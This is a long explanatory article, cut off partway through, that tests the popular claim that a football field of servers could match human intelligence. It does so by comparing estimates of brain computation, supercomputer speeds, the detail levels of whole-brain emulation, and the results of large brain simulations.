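# Estimating the computing hardware needed for human-level intelligence, and whether a football field of servers would be enough

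## The football-field claim and the terms needed to test it

An estimate of human-level hardware is the amount of computing equipment a machine would need to do what a human mind does. People who make these estimates usually treat the brain as a kind of computer, work out how much computing it does, and then ask when anyone could buy that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of this kind, according to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The resulting numbers run to fifteen digits or more, so writers often replace them with something easier to picture, such as a building or a football field of servers.

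### Where the claim comes from

The earliest traced version of the claim that mentions football fields dates from March 2008. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a long article in the science magazine Seed, described a visit to Blue Brain, the neuroscientist Henry Markram's project in Lausanne to build a brain simulation, a program that reproduces the activity of nerve cells. Markram had a working model of a sliver of rat brain and told Lehrer that only the computers were now holding the project back. He estimated that simulating a whole human brain would mean processing about 500 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million billion bytes), and the electricity would cost about $3 billion a year with the chips of the day. If computers kept improving at the same pace, he expected to model a complete human brain on a single machine within ten years.

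Lehrer wrote in a parenthesis among these figures that, given current technology, such a machine "would be the size of several football fields". He did not attribute the remark to Markram and gave no arithmetic for it.

*The computing power of the brain*, a 2026 opinion column by Loos in a US farm paper, contains a version with a single field. Loos quotes a passage, credited to Duke University, that puts the brain at 100 to 1,000 petaflops (a unit of computing speed, explained below) and adds that a 100-petaflop supercomputer draws about 15 million watts and covers about an American football field. One field matches only the bottom of that range, and the top would take ten. The passage is mainly about efficiency, since the brain runs on about 15 watts, and it includes a warning that nobody yet understands how brains work well enough for a direct comparison. The popular claim that one field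 of servers would be intelligent is in neither Lehrer nor the Duke passage, and it requires the further assumption that equal computing brings equal intelligence.

Writers compared brain-scale computers to large buildings long before they compared them to football fields. McCulloch (1949), in *The brain computing machine*, described the brain to electrical engineers as some ten billion relays. McCulloch wrote that a vacuum-tube computer with that many relays would not fit in a large building, and that it would take Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. The Foresight Institute has published a version that names the Empire State Building and credits the engineer Vannevar Bush, which may be the same remark changed by years of retelling. More recently, the computer engineer Steve Furber said in the University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain* that a full-scale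 model would need an aircraft hangar and tens of megawatts. The Stanford computer scientist Kwabena Boahen comes closest to a claim about intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *How Much Power Does It Take To Simulate The Human Brain?*, Boahen estimated that a processor as smart as the human brain would need 10 megawatts.

Markram's electricity bill is hard to reconcile with any of these. At 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, $3 billion a year buys about 2.7 billion watts, a figure that La Razón's *Tu cerebro funciona con 12 vatios* still attributed to Blue Brain in 2025. That power would supply about 180 fields at the Duke passage's 15 million watts each. Unless Lehrer had far denser equipment in mind, the several fields and the $3 billion describe different machines. Floor space no longer sets much of a limit in any case. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future* (Goldman and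 Rapp, 2026) reports data centres as large as dozens of football fields.

### The three parts of the claim

Every version of the football-field claim relies on a figure for the brain's computing capacity, a figure for the servers' capacity, and an assumption, usually unstated, that someone has the right program to run on the servers.

Published estimates of the brain's computing power span twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, according to *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, an article from AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts. A writer can therefore make one football field of servers look like more than enough or far too little just by choosing the estimate.

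The figure for the servers, however, goes out of date. Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, was twice as fast as the machine in the Duke passage and occupied 5,600 square feet, an area that Popular Science's *Meet the new fastest supercomputer in the world* compared to two tennis courts.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that a million billion operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adds the condition "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". That condition is important. When Fujitsu's K was the world's most powerful supercomputer, Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* credited it with computing four times as fast as a brain and holding ten times as much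 data, but no one considered K a mind.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing program matters. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, describes two extremes. At one, the brain uses easy ideas, and whoever first gets enough hardware will need only a little tinkering to build something about as good as a brain. At the other, evolution found algorithms that nobody knows, and making up for them with raw computing would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware". Grace expects the truth to lie somewhere between. Markram hoped to avoid the problem by copying the brain's cells faithfully enough that its abilities would come with them. "If we build this brain right, it will do everything," he told Lehrer. A later Scientific American article on the same programme, *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, suggested that the brain might be simulated before anyone fully understood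 it. Copying the brain still requires knowing which details to copy.

### Units of computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers like 3.7 and 0.21. The amount of computing is measured in FLOP, and the rate is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a machine a tenth as fast needs ten days for the same work. "Flops" often means the rate in the literature, so a petaflop machine runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

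The small raised number in 10¹⁵ means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Raising that number by one multiplies the value by ten, so 10¹⁸ is a thousand times 10¹⁵. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018), the Summit supercomputer's speed was 200 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need 305 days to do what Summit did in one second.

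Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by IFLScience, puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second, a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Heffernan reports in *Thoughts on Thinking* that LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest machine on the November 2026 list of supercomputers, reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

| Operations per second | Machine or estimate | Source |
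|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10¹³ | Blue Brain's computer, 2008 | Lehrer |
| 10¹⁵ | The brain: more likely than not enough to match it | Carlsmith |
| 10¹⁷ | One football field of cabinets, in the Duke passage | Loos |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| 10¹⁸ | The brain, in Madhavan's estimate | IFLScience |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | LineShine, November 2026 | Heffernan |

The rows are only roughly comparable because operations differ in precision. Oak Ridge expected Summit to run up to four times faster on some AI work that needs only less precise arithmetic.

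Markram's 500 petabytes does not belong in the table, because bytes measure how much data the machine must handle, not how fast it must handle it. Storage on that scale arrived roughly on schedule, though the complete human brain did not. In the year Markram's ten years ran out, Summit's file system held 250 petabytes, half of what he had asked for.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When enough signals reach it close together in time, the voltage briefly collapses, and a pulse called a spike runs down the cell's long fibre towards other neurons. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. According to McCulloch, the body of a single large cell can have as many as a thousand fibre endings on it. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes their strengths.

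The human brain has around 86 billion neurons, according to a Medical Xpress (2021) report on the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Synapses are harder to count. The neuroscientist Liqun Luo, writing in Nautilus, uses about 100 trillion. In another instalment of the same series, Heffernan cites two studies of the neocortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer. One found an average of 164 trillion synapses in five young men, and the other estimated about 150 trillion. So 100 trillion (10¹⁴) is a fair round number, though it may be somewhat low. The "trillion synapses" in Lehrer's article is too low by a factor of at least a hundred.

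Estimates of how often neurons spike have also changed. McCulloch thought a typical neuron spiked about 20 times a second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 times a second.

Markram's 2008 figure of 500 petabytes comes to 5,000 bytes for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Heffernan calculates that storing only the strength of each synapse, as a single ordinary number, takes four bytes per synapse, or 400 terabytes in all, less than a thousandth of Markram's total. Most of the difference is presumably biological detail, since Blue Brain's programmers treated each neuron as 400 separate compartments and calculated the chemistry of every one.

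Blue Brain's computer, in a basement in Lausanne, consisted of four refrigerator-sized boxes and was barely fast enough for 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. At the same level of detail, a human brain would need about three million such computers if one scales by synapses, or nine million if one scales by neurons. That comes to something like 10²⁰ operations per second and well over ten million boxes, which would not fit on several hundred football fields. Lehrer's aside was therefore not based on scaling up Blue Brain's computer.

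### Accelerators, racks, training and running

A modern AI data centre gets most of its speed from accelerators, chips that do very many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the GPU, which was first designed for computer graphics. Summit had 27,648 GPUs alongside its ordinary processors, and Nvidia, which supplied them, told Data Center Knowledge that they provided 95 percent of its performance. The servers that hold these chips are mounted in cabinets called racks. Summit had about 250 of them, each the size of a refrigerator. To convert a floor area into FLOP/s, we need to know how many racks fit on it, how many accelerators each rack holds and how fast each accelerator works.

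Whether a football field of servers would be enough depends partly on whether they have to train the system or only run it. Training is the computing that creates an AI system. A program works through data and repeatedly adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running, or inference, is the computing the finished system uses each time it works. Training takes a total amount of computing, measured in FLOP, which developers can spread over more machines or more months. Running a system at a given speed requires a rate of computing, measured in FLOP/s. A field of servers fast enough to run a human-level system might take centuries to train one, and a data centre that had trained one could perhaps run thousands of copies.

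The football-field claim is about the hardware needed to run a human-level intelligence, not to train one, because estimates of the brain's operations per second describe a brain already at work. Byrnes explicitly makes the same restriction and gives separate odds for a machine that thinks at human speed and one that thinks at a fifth of that speed. A brain does not separate running from training so cleanly, because it keeps learning while it works. A simulation copied from measured cells also does not need training in the usual sense, although Markram planned to put a simulated rat brain into a robot and let it learn from experience.

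### Why the answer matters

The most obvious use of an estimate is in forecasting. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as machines that do as many computations as a brain at no greater cost than running a brain, and gives a 30 percent chance that it had already arrived. Grace argues that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when this hardware does. If the hardware already exists and human-level AI does not, then hardware was not the only thing missing.

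Who could have such a system depends on its cost. Using 2015 hardware prices and the brain estimates then in circulation, Grace found that human-level computing cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. The low end is less than the hourly wage of almost any worker in a rich country, while no government could afford a week at the high end.

The amount of hardware needed also affects how easily regulators could monitor it. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* considers a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, almost certainly safe and a top-ten supercomputer almost certainly able to run a dangerously powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks where the line between them falls. Byrnes puts it low, giving a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people had found the right algorithm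 and spent a few years refining it. Regulators could find a football field of servers by its electricity use alone, since the 15 million watts in the Duke passage would supply about 10,000 homes. Gaming PCs would be much harder to find, because Byrnes had seen reports that 130,000 of the relevant graphics cards had been sold, mostly to private buyers.

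## Deciding whether to match the brain's workings or its performance

Byrnes's gaming PC and Lehrer's several football fields are far apart largely because Byrnes was estimating the hardware for a machine that thinks as well as a person, by any method, while Lehrer was describing one that reproduces a brain cell by cell. Anyone making an estimate has to choose between these targets first, and the choice alone can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or much more.

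Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed for each approach. In a 2005 book, which *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises, he reckoned that the brain handles about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and that modelling each one takes about 1,000 calculations, so emulating the brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He thought 10¹⁶ would be enough for a machine that only has to do the same work as each brain region, because a program can do that work without tracking all the parts of the region's neurons. The LineShine supercomputer has 220 times the computing power Kurzweil thought this would need, but emulating the brain would take four or five LineShines.

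A faithful copy of a brain would do everything the brain does, so the faithful copy that needs the least hardware sets an upper limit on the hardware needed for human-level performance. The hardware needed for performance doesn't set an upper limit for a copy, because a machine might do every human job with nothing inside it that resembles a neuron. Most current AI systems are not built like brains. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says of artificial neural networks that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI as a matter of "discovering new routes to intelligence".

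### What counts as human-level

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) ranked criteria for success in copying a brain. A copy meets one of the lower criteria if it produces typical brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. Higher criteria require the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then the memories and skills of one particular person. A criterion near the top requires the copy to be able to do all the tasks of a normal human job. This is roughly what people mean when they ask whether a field of servers would be intelligent, but Sandberg and Bostrom left it out of their analysis, along with consciousness and personal identity, because they found all three poorly understood and hard to test.

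A job is still a loose standard, because jobs differ in the range of tasks they involve and the reliability they require. Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, an interview from about 2011 with Luis Bettencourt of Los Alamos National Laboratory, puts the visual cortex alone at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, as much as Carlsmith's central figure for the entire brain. Bettencourt added that the best programs then identified objects correctly 70 to 90 percent of the time, and that a pedestrian who recognised cars only nine times in ten would soon be killed.

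Speed matters just as much. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human pace, hardware that runs at a tenth of that rate can run it at a tenth of the pace, if it has enough memory. That might be fast enough to write a history book but too slow to drive a car. Sandberg and Bostrom count a copy of a brain as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the original.

The hardware needed also depends on how many minds it must run and how fast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses the "brain-equivalent" as a rough unit for judging whether a quantity of computing corresponds to one mind or a million, and describes counts in this unit as accurate only to within a factor of ten. The field in the Duke passage, with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, could run a hundred minds if each needs 10¹⁵. Using Madhavan's figure of 10¹⁸, it could run one mind at a tenth of human speed. For the same estimate of the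 brain, running a million minds at full speed takes ten million times as much hardware as running one at a tenth of full speed.

### The eleven levels of detail

Copying a brain means deciding how much of its biology to keep. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted an emulation, a model that reproduces the internal causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this differs from reproducing behaviour alone, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

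Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale for emulation from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. From level 4 down the table, each level keeps everything in the level above it and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
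| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
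| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

Each computing figure is the number of things to track, multiplied by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. At level 6, 10¹⁸ concentrations each take 1,000 operations per update and are updated 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²⁵ operations per second. (The inputs for level 4 multiply out to 10¹⁹, although Sandberg and Bostrom print 10¹⁸.) Memory grows much more slowly at first, rising by only a quarter between levels 4 and 5 while the computing rises ten-thousandfold.

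At the Duke passage's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per football field, level 3 would take a hundredth of a field, level 4 ten fields and level 5 100,000 fields. Level 6 would take 100 million fields, about the area of France. Denser modern hardware shrinks all of these areas by the same factor.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on the level chosen, and nobody knows which level is right. Sandberg and Bostrom's method depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop affecting what happens above. This is true of computers, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. It isn't true of turbulent fluids, where small eddies keep influencing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains turn out to be like turbulence. They also point out that the coarser levels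 need less computing but far more understanding. A programmer can work at level 10 with basic mechanics, whereas level 1 requires a theory of how people think.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus fell on levels 4 to 6, which still leaves a ten-million-fold range in computing. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They analysed an intermediate case, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that change over short periods, and found it within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus. Colossus's 100,000 accelerators could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, which is about a hundredth of the roadmap's figure for level 5. But their model leaves out the lasting changes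 in synapses that store memories, so a brain emulated this way could never learn a colleague's name and would do poorly at a job, despite being a fairly detailed copy.

### The large simulations

In *Simulating the brain with a supercomputer*, Kastrenakes recalls Blue Brain's simulated column of rat cortex. It had 10,000 neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments, which puts it at about level 5.

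IBM's group at Almaden focused on simulating ever larger brains. *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (Fischetti, 2011) reports that the group simulated a mouse's brain on 512 processors of a Blue Gene supercomputer, a rat's on 2,048 and a cat's on 24,576. With 147,456 processors, it reached about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The 4.5 percent in the title assumes a brain of 20 billion neurons, which is about right for the cortex alone. A billion is little more than 1 percent of the whole brain's 86 billion neurons. IBM predicted that matching the human cortex would take 880,000 processors, which it hoped to have by 2019. This prediction looks like a simple extrapolation of size, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a cat has 3 percent as many synapses as a human, and scaling up the cat model accordingly gives about 820,000 processors.

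The best-known run took place in 2013 on Japan's K computer. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the research institute RIKEN, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and Germany's Jülich research centre simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses using NEST, an open-source program for networks of spiking neurons. K's 82,944 processors took about 40 minutes to simulate each second, according to TweakTown's *Supercomputer takes 40 minutes to simulate 1 second of a human brain*, so the network ran about 2,400 times slower than real time. Dice's *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013) quotes Markus Diesmann, who led the team, as calling it 1 percent of the human brain's network. The simulation had 2 percent of the brain's neurons and, if the brain has 100 trillion synapses, 10 percent of its synapses.

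This run lets us check the roadmap. K's measured speed was about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10¹⁸ for a level-4 model with 10¹⁵ synapses, so a network with a hundredth of the synapses should need about 10¹⁶. By that estimate, K could have run the simulation in real time. Arithmetic probably explains little of the 2,400-fold slowdown. When a neuron spikes, the program must send the signal to thousands of others, many of them on different processors. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this traffic as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that simulations of mammal brains run short of memory and of bandwidth between chips before they run short of FLOP/s.

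Zanichelli and colleagues also describe two simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain. One, from 2021, modelled the cerebellum, the densely packed region at the back of the brain, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on K 578 times slower than real time. It had 40 times as many neurons as the 2013 network but half the synapses, and it ran four times faster, which suggests that neuron count is a poor guide to how hard a simulation is to run. The other, the Digital Twin Brain, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

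In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced that its researchers and the Allen Institute in Seattle had built a model of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. According to Liarokapis's blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), it takes 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity and represents each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments. This level of detail is similar to Blue Brain's, but the model has a thousand times as many neurons. Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, according to GeekWire. If the simulation used the whole machine, a model with 100 trillion synapses would need about 5 × 10²² calculations per second to run in real time at the same efficiency. This time the roadmap's figure for level 5,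 10²², is fairly close, at about a fifth of that.

The JUPITER project in Germany is larger, but reports have overstated its results. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that Diesmann's team had shown that JUPITER could run a network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The paper that Golosio, Diesmann and colleagues published in December 2025 only extrapolates to that size. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To estimate what bigger networks would need, they had four GPUs each build their share of one, without building the rest, and measured the memory and time this took. No spikes travelled through these partial networks. The team also estimates that the human cortex has more than three times the 100 trillion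 connections Tangermann cited.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat column | 10,000 | 30 million | 4 refrigerator-sized boxes | not given | Lehrer |
| IBM, 2011 | about 1 billion | 10 trillion | 147,456 processors | not given | Fischetti |
| K, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | TweakTown |
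| K, cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 | Liarokapis |
| Leonardo, random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | not given | Golosio and colleagues |

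### Why none of them behaved intelligently

None of these networks could hold a conversation or do a job. Tangermann repeats the explanation that Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, gave New Scientist. Researchers may manage simulations "of the size of a brain", Nowotny said, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

The difference lies mostly in the wiring. In Golosio and colleagues' Leonardo network, any neuron could connect at random to any other. The Digital Twin Brain's builders did better by using MRI scans of real brains, but the scans divide the brain into blocks three millimetres across. A typical block holds about two million neurons, and the scans don't show which of them connect to each other, although a person's skills and memories presumably depend on those connections.

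The simulations reproduced general activity. The mouse cortex on Fugaku is in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex that matches the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys. The cerebellum model went further and produced plausible firing rates for a reflex that steadies the eyes. The Digital Twin Brain came closest to a mental task. After its builders trained it to predict how people would rate emotional pictures, its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. This is a respectable result for a model of brain scans, but the model is still far from being able to form its own opinion of a picture.

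These networks also haven't gone through a period of development. Bettencourt noted that a brain takes in perhaps a trillion pixels a day, that nobody had trained a brain model on anything like that much data, and that such models would need to develop as an infant does. At the pace of the 2013 run, K would need 2,400 years to simulate one year, and the Digital Twin Brain would need at least 65.

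Diesmann thinks that size matters in itself, and told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That may be true of their dynamics, but so far the simulations that behave most like animals are among the smallest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on a complete map of the connections in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, placed in a simulated body, reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviour. Models built on the fruit fly's wiring map correctly predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, few enough for a single GPU to simulate. Such a simulation, with the right wiring, comes closer to reproducing behaviour than one that runs on 14,012 GPUs without it.

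More hardware alone will not close this gap for humans. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a review which found that the faithfulness of a digital brain depends fundamentally on how much of the living brain researchers can measure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will never be able to record every neuron in a working human brain, so modellers would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) gives a more hopeful outlook, suggesting that scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function within several years and that human brain emulation might be possible within our lifetime.

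### Storing a human wiring map

To get that structure, researchers would slice a preserved brain and photograph every slice in enough detail to see the synapses. The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. Business Today reports that imaging it took 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The technology commentator Aakash Gupta scaled this up to 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 million petabytes) for a whole brain, and estimated that storing it would cost tens of billions of dollars and take up hundreds of acres of data centre. An American football field covers about 1.3 acres, so even 200 acres would be about 150 fields.

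The storage needed depends heavily on how sharp the images are. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes if each three-dimensional pixel is 10 nanometres across, but only 128 to 180 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte) at 25 nanometres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) assumes 18 nanometres and one byte per pixel, and estimates 205.7 exabytes, which would take about $2.3 billion of hard disks at 2023 prices. Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction. That would cut Gupta's total to 11 exabytes, and if floor space shrinks in proportion, his 200 acres would become little more than one football field.

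The finished model would contain hardly any of this data. Researchers would use the images to find out which neurons connect and how strongly, and could then archive or delete them. Sandberg and Bostrom's level-4 brain needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, less than a hundred-thousandth of Gupta's 1.4 zettabytes.

### Simulation figures quoted as intelligence figures

AI developers are not trying to photograph a brain, and the storage needed for such photographs has no bearing on how much hardware a program needs to match a person at work. Gupta nevertheless used the zettabytes to argue that the wiring map should "mass-humble every AI lab on the planet". People who repeat the popular football-field claim make the same mistake when they treat Lehrer's figure for a simulation as the hardware needed to match human performance.

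The same confusion can make the hardware needed look too small. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* states that, by Kurzweil's calculations, the hardware to simulate the brain already exists. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁶ by 2022, but that was Kurzweil's figure for matching the brain's performance. His figure for emulating the brain was 10¹⁹, and LineShine still falls short of it in 2026.

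Press coverage of the K computer has confused the brain's workings with its performance in both directions. Scientific American reported that K computes four times as fast as a brain, comparing its speed with an estimate of the brain's total capacity. TweakTown reported in a headline that K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of "a human brain", but the simulated network had only 2 percent of a brain's neurons. If both figures measured intelligence, K would be four times faster than a person and also 2,400 times slower than a small fraction of a person's brain.

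## Counting the operations of neurons and synapses

The most common way to estimate from biology how much computing would match the brain's performance is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the number of operations needed to represent one spike's effect. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, which range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. They share this method and differ mainly in their counts of synapses and spikes, so if the method is wrong, all nine are wrong.

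Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report, reasons that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program that receives and sends the same signals can therefore replace the neuron, however little of the neuron's chemistry it includes. The method then adds up the operations needed for three main processes: the effect of each arriving spike, each neuron's response to the spikes it receives, and learning.

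### The inputs

A typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the whole brain. The two neocortex counts mentioned earlier are near the bottom of this range, although they leave out the rest of the brain.

The average firing rate is harder to determine. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates took 100 as the average. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mostly because the energy spikes use limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. At 1.8 spikes a second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body, so McCulloch's figure of 20 cannot be the average. Electrode recordings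 tend to show higher rates than Lennie's, but they may be biased, because an electrode easily misses a cell that rarely fires. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a program can represent this with a single addition. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either there or not. It doesn't need much precision either. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

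Real synapses are more complicated than the simple model. The effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and its shape over that time may influence when the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this alone. Synapses are also unreliable, and some release their chemical signal less than one time in ten when a spike arrives. Carlsmith expects that a program can imitate this with random numbers and little computation, though Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, considers it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in some more complicated way. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for other things the simple model omits.

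The second set of operations to count computes each neuron's own response. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a synapse in this scheme needs no computation until a spike arrives, whereas a program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more to see whether it fires. These frequent updates roughly offset the smaller number of neurons.

How much each update costs depends on the model of the neuron:

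- The simplest unit in artificial neural networks adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, it costs 100 FLOP/s per neuron.
- A pair of equations published by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons for 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond, or about a million FLOP/s.

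Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the job requires and uses it as his high figure.

Learning is the third part of the estimate and one of Carlsmith's largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. One well-known family of learning rules strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that trains most artificial neural networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some more elaborate models give each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, and these might need up to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, but he thinks the true figure could be well under 1 FLOP because many of the changes are slow. In adult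 mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of the spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over two weeks.

The brain has other ways of signalling, including hormone-like molecules, electric fields and the non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith adds no operations for them. Some clearly matter to behaviour, but most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, so he expects that including them would add little computation. For example, a neuron may need to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of a hormone-like molecule. This is one of the weaker parts of the estimate, since it rests partly on the fact that neuroscientists have given these mechanisms less attention.

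### A low, a middle and a high case

In the low case, 10¹⁴ synapses each receive a spike every ten seconds, for a total of 10¹³ spikes a second. At one FLOP per spike, the synapses require 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons to 10¹¹, and at 100 FLOP/s each, they require another 10¹³ FLOP/s. Learning adds less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the total is between 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

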